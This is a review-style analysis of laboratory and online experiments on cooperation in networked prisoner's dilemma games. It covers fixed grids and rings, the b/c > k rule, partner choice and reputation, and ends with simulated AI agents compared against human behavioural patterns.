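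Players on the grids who copied the highest earner nearby would usually have learned to defect. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists this kind of learning, in which people see others benefit from free-riding, as one possible reason why networks fail to help cooperation. The grid experiments gave this idea little support, since players seemed to ignore their neighbours' earnings. But all the players could see those earnings, so there was no comparison group that could not.

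In Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, 144 participants in Brussels played 50 rounds in groups of sixteen on a grid, each with four neighbours. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and four groups saw only the choices. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, so cooperators needed an assortment above 0.2 to earn more than defectors. Defectors earned significantly more in both conditions.

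Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds whether or not people saw earnings, and the distributions of individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). But participants who could see earnings were more likely to change their choice when a neighbour who had made the opposite choice earned much more, and cooperators in particular switched to defection more often. In the fitted model, a given difference in earnings had about 2.4 times as strong an effect on people who could see it.

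Even participants who could not see earnings switched more often when the difference in earnings was large. They cannot have been reacting to the difference itself; as in Plön, large differences tend to occur in particular neighbourhoods, and people react to the neighbourhoods. Seeing the earnings can explain only the extra switching among participants who saw them.

That additional effect is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The model treats all 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups whose members influenced one another. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that participants may not have been imitating anyone. Cooperators who defected out of annoyance at a neighbour's much higher earnings would produce the same data.

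## When a fixed network does raise cooperation

In Plön and Madrid, the benefit-to-cost ratio was lower than the number of neighbours, so the b/c > k rule did not predict that the grid would raise cooperation. Rand and colleagues thought the ratio was also too low in most earlier experiments, and they ran two experiments on rings where it was sometimes high enough. When it was, people cooperated more on a fixed ring than with shuffled neighbours.

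### Two experiments on rings

The first experiment had 109 Yale students in 13 sessions of about eight people each. Everyone had two neighbours on a ring and could pay 20 points, 10 per neighbour, to give each of them 60, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. In seven sessions the ring stayed fixed for 50 rounds. In the other six, the computer shuffled the positions before every round, and the participants knew it. After each round, everyone saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

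Cooperation started at similar levels in the two treatments. It showed no significant trend over the 50 rounds on the fixed ring (p = 0.29) but declined with shuffled neighbours, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.03). In the second half of the game, people on the fixed ring cooperated significantly more (p = 0.04). This difference remains significant when each session counts as a single observation (p = 0.03). The same check isn't possible for the Madrid and Zaragoza experiments, which had only one group per network.

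*Physics of human cooperation* (Sánchez, 2018), a review of the field, reports 80% cooperation in this experiment. If that was the level on the fixed ring, the fitted model implies about 63% for the shuffled sessions in the second half. The difference is sizeable, but 63% is still about three times the level in Madrid's shuffled phase. The high ratio probably explains part of the gap with Madrid, and the small groups another part, since a neighbour in a ring of eight has a 2 in 7 chance of being a neighbour again after shuffling.

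Rand and colleagues ran the second experiment online, with 1,163 participants from the same marketplace that Suri and Watts had used. They tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. The ratio exceeds the number of neighbours in three of these nine combinations (4 and 6 with two neighbours, and 6 with four), and for those three they added shuffled controls. Each of the twelve treatments had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

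| | Fixed ring, b/c > k | Fixed ring, b/c ≤ k | Shuffled, b/c > k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in rounds 9 to 15 | no significant trend (p = 0.84) | falls (p = 0.03) | falls (p = 0.004) |
| Assortment | 0.14 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Cooperators' earnings minus defectors', in points per round | −7 | −43 | −25 |

In the final round, the odds that a player cooperated were about twice as high on fixed rings where the ratio b/c exceeded the number of neighbours k as on the other fixed rings (p = 0.002), and about 1.6 times as high as in the shuffled controls (p = 0.03). Cooperation was no higher on rings where b/c equalled k than on rings where b/c was below k.

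When the benefit-to-cost ratio is high, cooperating helps others more for the same cost, and people might have responded to that alone. Rand and colleagues therefore controlled for the ratio. The trends still differed (p = 0.004), and so did final cooperation, though that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

The evidence that cooperation was stable on the rings with b/c > k is weaker than the evidence that it differed from cooperation on the other rings. Seven rounds are too few to show that cooperation had stopped falling, and the estimated trend is so uncertain that cooperation could have been falling as fast as on the other rings. Over all 15 rounds, it fell about half as fast on the rings with b/c > k as on the others.

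### What the clusters were worth

The earnings in the table are close to what the payoffs imply. If cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbours, cooperators earn less by the cost of cooperating, which was 10 points per neighbour. That cost averaged about 47 points over the six combinations with b/c ≤ k, close to the observed gap of 43. It averaged about 27 over the three combinations with b/c > k, close to the gap of 25 in the shuffled controls. On the fixed rings with b/c > k, the gap was only 7, so clustering must have earned cooperators about 20 points per round, close to the 21 that an assortment of 0.14 would give them.

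Two effects of roughly equal size therefore shrank the gap from 43 points to 7. Clusters helped cooperators, and cooperators on the rings with b/c > k also had fewer neighbours to pay for.

Rand and colleagues conclude that defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators (p = 0.15), but this does not show that the two groups earned the same. Cooperators earn more only if assortment exceeds c/b, which is 0.17 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6 and 0.25 at a ratio of 4. Average assortment was below both thresholds, so clustering reduced the earnings disadvantage of cooperating but did not make it the better-paid choice.

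### The earlier experiments compared with the rule

For games without a single ratio, Rand and colleagues compared Q\* with k. The table below lists their figures and adds the later Brussels experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts, whose payoffs give a ratio of 5. It also gives Taylor, Day and Wild's exact threshold for populations of limited size, where it applies.

| Experiment | b/c or Q\* | Neighbours (k) | Exact threshold |
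|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Madrid | 5.67 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 on average | 6.4 on the ring |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | – |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, ring | 5 | 4 | 6 to 6.4 |
| Zaragoza, grid | 5.67 | 4 | 4.04 |
| Zaragoza, heterogeneous network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | – |
| Brussels | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Two experiments on choosing partners also included fixed networks for comparison. In both, the benefit-to-cost ratio was lower than the number of neighbours. One had a ratio of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours per player, and the other had a ratio of 2.2 and exactly 5 neighbours per player. Cooperation was not stable on either network.

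The first four rows fit the rule but support it only weakly, because when b/c is no higher than k, the rule predicts the same outcome as the view that networks never matter. Participants in some of these studies, including those of Cassar and of Suri and Watts, also did not see their neighbours' earnings, so they could not have copied successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues would not have expected stable cooperation in those studies even with a higher b/c.

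### The experiments that met the condition and failed

When Rand and colleagues wrote, two experiments had met the condition without producing stable cooperation, the Zaragoza experiment and Kirchkamp and Nagel's ring. Rand and colleagues attribute each failure to the experiment's design.

Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants how the payoffs worked, so people had to infer the rules from their own and their neighbours' choices and earnings. Rand and colleagues suggest that this made them experiment a lot, which breaks up clusters. That is plausible, but a ratio of 5 was too low anyway, because the exact threshold is at least 6 in a population of 18 to 20 with four neighbours each. The ratio was also too low in Brussels, where groups of sixteen needed 7.

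Population size does not explain the lack of a grid effect in Zaragoza, where the exact threshold was barely above 4. Rand and colleagues point out that the organisers ran only one group on each network, which gives two independent observations. But distant parts of the grid were almost independent of each other, so if the grid had strongly favoured cooperation, some sign of it should have appeared.

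They also suggest that high-school pupils may have experimented more and played less strategically than older participants. Pupils did switch often. The lines fitted to the Zaragoza grid data give a 42% chance that a player would defect in the round after they and all four neighbours had cooperated. On the rings with b/c > k, cooperators among cooperators defected only 5.1% of the time.

Age is a doubtful explanation for this, though. *Our Results*, a page by Nectunt, the group behind the Zaragoza experiment, reports a later study in which children aged 10 to 16 had no settled tendency to cooperate or defect and followed their neighbours. Beyond adolescence, the mechanisms behind cooperation did not depend on age. The Zaragoza participants were in their last year of school, so most were 16 or older. The biology students in Plön were older still, and 28% of the cooperators among cooperators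 switched to defection.

Another defence is that the threshold rises to k + 2 if players weigh their own last payoff, and Zaragoza just missed that threshold. But two of the three successful combinations on the rings, a ratio of 4 with two neighbours and a ratio of 6 with four, would only equal k + 2 and so would no longer meet the condition.

So the results of two experiments conflict directly, even though both used four neighbours and nearly the same ratio (5.67 in Zaragoza and 6 on the ring). The experiments differ in the form of the game (weak or strict), the network, the participants and the length, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Length may matter most. Sánchez puts cooperation in the online experiment at 40%, about the level in Zaragoza after the initial rapid fall, and a 15-round experiment would have missed much of the slow decline that followed.

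### Why a rule about imitation might predict people who do not imitate

The b/c > k rule comes from models in which players copy successful neighbours, but the grid experiments found little sign of copying. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may work for other reasons, and mainly suggest that it has to do with breaking even.

In the donation game, everyone earns zero if everyone defects. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns mb − kc. With one cooperating neighbour this is b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. The next table shows how many cooperating neighbours a cooperator needed in the online experiment to earn more than zero:

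| | 2 neighbours | 4 neighbours | 6 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| b/c = 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b/c = 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One cooperating neighbor is enough only in the three combinations with b/c > k. People who keep cooperating as long as they are no worse off than if everyone defected would therefore follow this rule without comparing themselves to anyone.

This explanation does not work for the weak game. In Madrid and Zaragoza, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earned zero, the same as if everyone defected, and a cooperator with even one cooperating neighbour earned more. People who only wanted to break even had no reason to stop cooperating, but cooperation fell anyway.

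Retaliation leads to the same threshold. A player who defects instead of cooperating saves kc per round, and each neighbour who responds by defecting takes away b. If b/c > k, one retaliating neighbour makes the defection a loss for as long as the retaliation lasts. On the Plön grid, defecting became a loss only if at least two neighbours retaliated.

The ring experiments do not settle whether repeated play alone can explain the stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues argue that it cannot, because people on the rings with a low b/c ratio also kept the same neighbours, yet their cooperation declined. But repeated play would produce the same pattern if a single neighbour's reply deters defection only when b/c > k. The clusters could also form because neighbours who respond to each other end up behaving alike. The shuffled control removes clusters and retaliation together, so it cannot separate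 their effects.

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* develops a similar idea into a model without imitation. Its players either always defect or follow a reciprocal strategy, in which they cooperate but stop playing for a while with any neighbour who defects. From time to time, each player estimates which strategy will earn more over the next few rounds and adopts it. Cooperation spreads through the whole network if players look more than one round ahead and the benefit-to-cost ratio is above a threshold that rises with the number of neighbours. However, these players can treat each neighbour separately, unlike participants on the rings.

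Even players without any foresight can show the effect, as the reinforcement learners simulated by Ezaki and Masuda did.

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) combines learning from experience with imitation. Its players sometimes copy a neighbour and sometimes try the opposite move for a while, keeping it if it earned more. A long enough trial of cooperation can raise a player's earnings because neighbours start to copy it, and a long trial of defection can lower them for the same reason. This could explain why, in the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c ≤ k but 5.1% of the time when b/c > k (p = 0.01). Defectors among defectors tried cooperation about equally often in both cases.

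The model still needs some imitation, and Hou and colleagues are mistaken in saying that Plön met the condition, since its benefit-to-cost ratio was 3 and each player had four neighbours. But the model supports a suggestion by Rand and colleagues that players in Plön switched often because the game was unfavourable. If so, frequent switching cannot be treated as an independent explanation for failures elsewhere.

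### How much depends on having two neighbours

A player who retaliates against a defector hurts one bystander when each player has two neighbours, and three when each has four. A ring with k = 2 is therefore close to a set of two-player games, in which people are good at sustaining cooperation. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments* compares earlier data from two-player and network games. In pairs with fixed partners, 29 of 57 participants ended with nearly the same earnings as their partner, a sign that they reciprocated. With changing partners, only 22 of 96 did, and in network games people mostly defected whatever the others did.

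Cooperation on a fixed network can be much higher when players choose separately for each neighbour than when they make one choice for all of them. *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (Jia, Romić and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 735 people played on a fixed lattice with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. Across five treatments, the share of players free to choose separately ranged from none to everyone, and the rest were constrained to a single choice. According to Kobe University (2025), cooperation was 14% when nobody was free and over 80% when everybody was. Most free players cooperated with neighbours who cooperated and defected against those who defected, whereas most constrained players defected in almost every round.

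The free players also cooperated more in the first round, before anyone could retaliate, perhaps because they expected targeted replies to keep their neighbours cooperative. Jia and colleagues had no shuffled control, so their experiment shows the effect of separate choices on a fixed network but not the effect of the network itself. Still, it makes it likely that the ring results depend on how closely a single choice can approximate a targeted one.

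The online ring experiment is not enough to fully answer this, because two of the three combinations with b/c > k had two neighbours, compared with only one of the other six. When Rand and colleagues compared cooperation, they controlled for b/c but not for the number of neighbours. They controlled for both when they compared assortment, and the effect of b/c > k remained.

The results for individual combinations suggest that having two neighbours is neither sufficient nor necessary for high cooperation. Among the three combinations where b/c = k, the one with two neighbours had the lowest cooperation in the final round. Among those where b/c > k, cooperation was highest with a ratio of 6 and four neighbours, and lowest with a ratio of 6 and two neighbours. Each figure is based on four sessions, so the order could be partly chance. But the case for the rule beyond k = 2 rests on one combination,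 a ratio of 6 with four neighbours, which about a hundred people played for 15 rounds.

### A second ring experiment, with and without punishment

*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) reported an experiment with 225 students at two Chinese universities. Each session lasted 50 rounds, a number participants did not know in advance. The median participant cooperated in 4% of rounds when neighbours changed every round and in 38% on a fixed ring with two neighbours. On a fixed network with four neighbours, the median was 9%.

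On the fixed ring with two neighbours, cooperation rose slowly after the first ten rounds instead of falling, and assortment was higher than in the control. People who cooperated more also earned more. However, some stretches of the ring may have been more cooperative than others, which would raise both cooperation and earnings for the people in them, so this correlation does not show that cooperating increased a person's earnings.

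Li and colleagues take this as confirmation of the 2014 result, but it does not confirm the b/c > k rule, because b/c here only equals the number of neighbours, 2. In their description, a cooperator loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, while a defector gains 1 and takes 1 from the other player. A player who switches from defection to cooperation therefore gives up 2 points and the other player gets 4 more, so the ratio is 2, not the 3 suggested by the cooperator's payoffs alone. On the online rings with the same ratio and two neighbours, cooperation ended low.

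The experiment therefore supports the idea that fixed neighbours raise cooperation when there are only two of them, but casts doubt on the exact threshold. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The difference between 4% and 38% is less certain than z = −8.05 implies, because the test treats every participant as independent and there were only two sessions per treatment.

Li and colleagues also tested whether punishment could make up for a ratio that is too low. In another treatment on the same ring, participants could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 point per neighbour to make each neighbour lose 4. Median cooperation was practically unchanged at 37%, and the median payoff per round fell from 1.52 to 0.58, about the same as with shuffled neighbours. Cooperation declined over time. With four neighbours, punishment did not raise cooperation either.

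They suggest that people understood punishment as an attack rather than a request to cooperate. The broadcast rule may have made this worse, since a player who punished a defecting neighbour also punished every other neighbour, including any who had cooperated.

### Objections and later tests

Sánchez, who helped run the Spanish experiments, accepts that a low ratio could explain the earlier null results but doubts the evidence for a threshold. Cooperation was twice as high in the laboratory as online, it did not rise steadily with the ratio's margin over the number of neighbours, and the online games were short. Another concern is that researchers run more than a thousand experiments a year on the online marketplace's pool of about 30,000 participants.

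The gap between 80% and 40% does little to weaken the main finding. The laboratory sessions had the most favourable combination, smaller groups and different participants, and the relevant comparison, between fixed and shuffled neighbours within each experiment, came out in the same direction both times. The lack of a steady rise is more damaging to the exact rule, though the rule predicts only whether selection favours cooperation, not how much people will cooperate. The games were also short, which remains a serious problem for any claim about stability.

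Sánchez called for replications, but nobody seems to have repeated the full set of nine combinations with people. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* repeats the ring design with AI models as players. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) returns to networks with hubs, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer. The researchers identified the people who insisted most on fair offers, and when these people occupied the hubs, proposers around them made fairer offers. This suggests that a network's effect can depend on which people occupy which positions, which the Zaragoza organisers left to chance. It is a different game, however, in which a responder who rejects an offer punishes only the person who made it.

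Easley and Guilfoos (2026), in *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, registered a plan to compare circles, crosses and lines, with 11 groups per shape at each of two continuation probabilities. The number of groups would be a clear improvement on most earlier comparisons. They expect contributions to be highest in the circle and lowest in the line. Because every network is fixed, the experiment can test the effect of shape but not the effect of keeping the same neighbours. It also doesn't vary the benefit-to-cost ratio, so it leaves the b/c > k threshold untested.

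## Networks whose members can choose their partners

On the grids and rings, the experimenters decided who played with whom, and a player with defecting neighbours could respond only by defecting against every neighbour. In other experiments, players could also cut ties and form new ones during the game. Cooperation was mostly higher in these experiments, and in some cases it did not decline until near the end of the game.

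### What leaving changes

Suppose a cooperator gives up 50 points per neighbour and each neighbour receives 100. A cooperator then gains 50 points per round from a tie to another cooperator and loses 50 from a tie to a defector. The cooperator can avoid that loss by cutting the tie or by defecting, and either choice takes 100 points per round from the defector. But defecting also takes 100 points from every cooperative neighbour, so cutting the tie is a way to retaliate against the defector alone.

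Players who can change their ties can also end up with different numbers of partners. When cooperators and defectors have the same number, cooperators earn more only if assortment exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 with these payoffs. If 90% of a cooperator's partners cooperate and 60% of a defector's do, the cooperator earns 40 points per tie and the defector earns 60. The cooperator still earns more in total if it has more than one and a half times as many partners.

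### Does cooperation still fall?

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, used these payoffs with online groups of about 20 people. According to *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), the computer first connected a random 20% of all pairs. Players made one choice for all their neighbours, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8. In two conditions, the computer also picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could cut the tie, or form one if there was none, without the other's consent.

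Cooperation fell when ties were fixed, when the computer shuffled them every round, and when it picked only 10% of pairs for a chance to change their tie. Cooperation held steady when the computer picked 30% of pairs. Participants tended to cut ties with defectors and form ties with cooperators.

In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) had 200 students in Göttingen choose whether to cooperate with each of three partners separately. The students played in groups of ten for 30 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. In half the groups, either partner could end a partnership after any round, and the computer then gave both of them random new partners.

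Cooperation averaged about 73% in these groups, judging by the number of cooperating pairs, and about 55% in the groups with fixed partners, judging by their earnings. The paper gives 48% for the fixed groups, but that is their first-round rate and is too low to produce the earnings the paper reports. The groups already differed by 11 percentage points in the first round, before anyone could leave, so much of the gain seems to come from people knowing that a partner could leave them.

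Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, had groups of 24 play twelve rounds with payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and −1. Players started with five neighbours each and could make up to one, three or five changes to their ties every round, every third round or only once, depending on the version of the experiment. They could cut a tie alone, but a new one needed the other person's consent. With changes every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then fell in the last rounds to the level of the fixed networks.

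Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, found the same drop among 150 people in Seoul, who knew that they would play exactly 20 rounds. Cooperation started at 54%, rose gradually and then fell sharply to 21% in the last round. The threat of losing a partner cannot deter anyone from defecting in the last round, because there are no later rounds to play together.

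### How often ties need to change

In the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, offering 10% of pairs for a change each round meant 19 pairs in a group of 20, or about one decision per player. That was not enough to sustain cooperation. Wang and colleagues, however, found a significant increase in cooperation when players could make a single change every three rounds. More frequent changes raised it further, by smaller and smaller amounts and with no sign of a threshold. Wang's players could choose whom to approach and could see everyone's last five moves, while Rand's had to take whichever pair the computer offered. A well-chosen change may therefore have as much effect as several random ones.

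Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested the widest range of what they call rewiring rates, the share of pairs picked per round. They placed 1,529 people in 90 groups averaging 17 members, with the same payoffs and the same kind of one-sided decisions as in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. They used nine rates from 0% to 100%, with ten groups at each. Everyone played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

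Cooperation began at about 65% on average and held up best when the rate at which people could change ties was 70%. At low rates, people took any tie they could get, so cooperators accumulated defecting neighbours and eventually defected too. At very high rates, defectors reattached to cooperators faster than cooperators could cut those ties. Rates between 70% and 90% were the only ones at which cooperators cut ties with defectors faster than new ones formed.

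Part of the difficulty comes from the one-sided rule. If a defector always wants a tie to a cooperator who never wants it, chance decides which of them gets their way each time the computer picks the pair, so in the long run the tie exists half the time at any rewiring rate. If new ties needed both players' consent, the cooperator could end the tie permanently. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who in a later set of games let players change their ties to all 23 others every round and saw no loss of cooperation. Shirado and colleagues also expect that mutual consent would have changed their result.

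The simple case does not explain why 70% did best, because in it a faster rate only brings the pair to the halfway point sooner. The peak probably depends on how selective people were, and they became more selective as they gained ties. With ten groups per rate, the peak's exact position is uncertain, and Shirado and colleagues emphasize the hump shape more than the 70% figure.

Their results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that a rate of 30% is enough. In their experiment, cooperation visibly declined at that rate under almost the same rules. The most obvious difference is length. The 2011 games continued with probability 0.8 after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average and may have been too short to show a slow decline.

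### Reactions to neighbours

In these experiments, defectors were more likely to return to cooperation when more of their neighbours cooperated, unlike in the moody pattern found on the grids. In the curves Shirado and colleagues fitted to all their groups, a defector returned to cooperation 10% of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 59% of the time if all had. In the lines fitted to the Plön grid data, the chance falls from 22% to 14% over the same range.

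The freedom to change ties can't be the whole reason, because Jordan and colleagues found the same positive response on the fixed networks in the 2011 data (p = 0.015). They point out that people on the grids could see that defectors earned more, which may have discouraged those inclined to return to cooperation. Participants in the 2011 data saw only their neighbours' choices.

Jordan and colleagues also propose that when ties change quickly, people cooperate to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours do. Over all rounds, though, defectors in the 30% condition responded to cooperative neighbours too (p = 0.003), so this explanation can hold for at most part of the game.

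### Do defectors still earn more?

In an experiment in Seoul, defectors earned more at first and cooperators earned more later. Two people played together only if both proposed it, they chose separately whether to cooperate with each partner, and each additional partner cost more than the last. Pairs of cooperators continued to the next round 96% of the time, compared with 21% for mixed pairs and 14% for pairs of defectors. Defectors made more proposals than cooperators, but others accepted fewer of their proposals.

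The Göttingen results imply a similar reversal. A player's partner cooperated in the same round for 85% of cooperative moves and 40% of defections, so a cooperative move earned 20 cents on average and a defection 16. Most of the reversal comes from players choosing separately for each partner. In a companion experiment with three fixed partners and the same payoffs, the outcomes Fehl and Semmann report work out at 15 cents for a cooperative move and 14 for a defection. Being able to leave partners widened this small advantage.

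Under the broadcast rule, the result depends on whether cooperators cut ties. In the games by Wang and colleagues, cooperators mostly kept their ties. Only 10% of changes were cuts, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals, and in some conditions nearly everyone was connected to everyone else by round four. In a fully connected group, a defector always earns more than a cooperator. With 22 cooperators and two defectors, for example, each defector would earn 155 points per round under these payoffs, and each cooperator would earn 82.

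The payoffs explain this tolerance. A cooperator gained 4 points from a new tie to another cooperator and lost only 1 from a tie to a defector, so players used their limited changes to add partners. Even two defectors gained a point each from a tie. Adding the same number to all four payoffs would leave everyone's incentives unchanged on a fixed network, but it can change them when players choose their ties, because they can then compare the payoff from a tie with having none.

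Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the payoff for cooperating with a defector from −1 to −5 and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −1. The share of cuts rose to 22%. In seven of nine games, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the twelve rounds. The players were experienced, since 108 people filled the 2,256 places in all 94 games, averaging about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience.

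### What networks form

Players built quite different networks, but cooperators usually had the better positions. In Seoul, cooperators formed a dense core and defectors moved around a sparse edge. Some early defectors who later tried to cooperate could not join the core because the cooperators already had their partners. The experiment had four sessions and no control group with fixed ties, so it doesn't show how much choosing partners increased cooperation.

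In Göttingen, the limit of three partners prevented such a core. Cooperators instead formed small groups in which a person's partners were also each other's partners. Fehl and colleagues' score for this clustering was 11.0, compared with 7.4 in simulations in which players cut ties at random. Players could not see who their partners' partners were, so these groups must have formed as a by-product of people staying with cooperators and leaving defectors.

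Shirado and colleagues found that networks had 60% to 70% of all possible ties at every rewiring rate above zero. Cooperators ended up with more ties than defectors and in more central positions.

### Choosing partners or knowing their past

People can only avoid defectors if they know who they are, so the effect of choosing partners is easily confused with that of reputation. The experiments differed in what players could learn about someone before a tie formed:

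| | Who decides on a new tie | What players know about a possible partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | One member of a random pair | Last move |
| Shirado and colleagues | One member of a random pair | Last move |
| Wang and colleagues | Both | Last five moves |
| Fehl and colleagues | The computer, at random | Nothing, unless they have met before |
| Sohn and colleagues | Both | Their own recent games with that person |

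Cooperation was still high in the last two experiments even without a public record. A later experiment by Melamed and colleagues addressed the role of reputation directly. According to their abstract, which Bownds (2018) reprints, networks that changed produced very high cooperation even when participants knew nothing of one another's reputations.

Reputation seems to raise cooperation much less when players cannot choose their partners. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-player games in groups of six. Some learned only the results of their own games, while others learned the results of every game in the group. The extra information did not raise cooperation.

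When people can choose their partners, knowing more about others' past actions can raise cooperation further. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* describes an experiment in which 364 people formed ties and played a public goods game. Cooperation was almost twice as high when they could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only those of their direct contacts. That information was free, whereas *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation in changing networks.

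Together, these results suggest that knowing how others behaved in the past promotes cooperation mainly when people can use that knowledge to choose partners. The comparison is indirect because the games and group sizes differed.

When people can change partners, selfish people might cooperate just to keep good ones, or the option to change might help only where some people are already inclined to cooperate. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) tested these possibilities in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*. They first classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then put them in networks of one type or an equal mix. As the title indicates, a prosocial orientation changed how ties developed and fostered cooperation.

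### What this says about fixed networks

These experiments show that control over one's ties affects cooperation. That doesn't mean an imposed pattern of ties does too, because the patterns in these experiments resulted largely from how people behaved. Wang and colleagues started some groups as four separate cliques and others as random networks, and the starting network made no qualitative difference to cooperation.

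Network reciprocity, in which cooperation is favoured when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours (b/c > k), also cannot explain the results. In the groups of 17 studied by Shirado and colleagues, a density of 60% to 70% gave each player about ten neighbours. The benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2, yet cooperation remained fairly steady at the best rewiring rate. In the three broadcast-rule experiments that included a fixed-network control, cooperation declined on the fixed networks, as it had on the grids.

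Fehl and colleagues thought that people's positions on imposed networks were unrelated to their behaviour, and that this might explain the earlier null results. They predicted that, under the broadcast rule, a network would probably raise cooperation only if its ties could change. The ring experiments of 2014 went against that prediction, because fixed neighbours sometimes raised cooperation. Melamed and colleagues likewise report realistic conditions under which fixed networks matched changing ones.

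Being able to change neighbours does not always increase cooperation. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid with empty cells and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds as the people at their borders tired of being exploited. Someone who moves away from a defector on a grid may also have to leave cooperative neighbours, and cannot stop the defector from following.

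## AI agents in the same game

Researchers have also placed AI agents in these networks. Some hope the agents can replace human participants, who are expensive to recruit and pay. Others want to know how groups of AI agents will behave when each agent's interests conflict with the group's. Both kinds of researchers can use the experiments on people as a benchmark. It is a demanding one because an agent can reproduce one human pattern and miss the others.

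### Five requirements

Jung and Hoey took five patterns from the 2014 comparison by Grujić and colleagues and asked whether simulated players would reproduce them:

1. Cooperation doesn't depend on the network once players have more than two neighbours.
2. Cooperation starts high, falls and levels off above zero.
3. Players who cooperate more earn less.
4. Most players are moody conditional cooperators.
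5. The rest mostly or always make the same choice.

Players who toss biased coins would meet the first and third requirements without reacting to anyone. The second and fourth are harder to meet because they depend on how players respond to what happens.

### Agents guided by social emotion

Jung and Hoey's agents follow affect control theory, a sociological theory in which people share feelings about roles and actions and prefer to behave in ways that fit those feelings. Each agent represents itself as a mixture of a "friend" and a "scrooge", and cooperation fits a friend better than defection. The agent also spends up to ten seconds per decision searching for the moves that would earn the most. The software could track only one opponent, so each agent treated all its neighbours as a single player whose action was the average of theirs.

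Jung and Hoey had 169 agents play 60 rounds per game on a grid or on one of two random networks, with about five or eight neighbours on average. They used three sets of payoffs and ran 20 games for every combination. One version of the agents used default ratings of how good, powerful and active cooperating and defecting are, and the other used ratings from a survey of people who had played the game. For comparison, they also ran agents that copied either their highest-earning neighbour or a random one.

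| Requirement | Default version | Survey version | Imitating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with no significant difference between networks | 96% | 91% | 6% |
| Cooperation over time | nearly flat | nearly flat | fell to zero or rose |
| Combinations in which cooperators earned significantly less | 100% | 74% | 30% |
| Combinations with more cooperation after cooperating | 100% | 4% | 100% |
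| Combinations with more cooperation among cooperators | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Mix of player types | matched in every combination by one setting | never matched | matched in 3% of combinations |

Jung and Hoey count the first, third and fifth requirements as met, the fourth as partly met and the second as not met. The imitating agents met only the fourth.

The first row counts a round as a match when a statistical test finds no significant difference between the three networks. As in the human experiments, passing such a test doesn't prove equality. But with about 3,380 agents per network, the default version's result does mean that any differences were small. Samples this large can also make tiny differences statistically significant. In one setting, the imitating agents ended with 0.00%, 0.24% and 0.03% cooperation on the three networks. This counted as a failure of network invariance, although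 the largest gap was eight agents out of 3,380 and almost everyone defected on all three networks.

The default agents may also have passed simply because they largely ignored their neighbours, so the network could hardly affect them. With one setting, they cooperated 50.5% of the time when most of their neighbours had cooperated and 49.1% when most had defected.

The partial match on moody conditional cooperation is weaker than it looks, because the two versions did well on different halves of it. The default version was more likely to cooperate after cooperating, but it seldom responded to its neighbours. Lasting differences between agents could produce the first result. The survey version responded to its neighbours more often, but was rarely more likely to cooperate after cooperating. No single setting passed both halves in more than four of the nine combinations of payoffs and network.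 The test also did not check whether agents stop responding to their neighbours after defecting, which is what made the rule moody in Madrid.

The requirement for player types concerns only the order of the groups. In one example that met it, 29% of the agents mostly cooperated and 29% mostly defected. But in Madrid's first fixed phase, steady defectors outnumbered steady cooperators 41 to 3.

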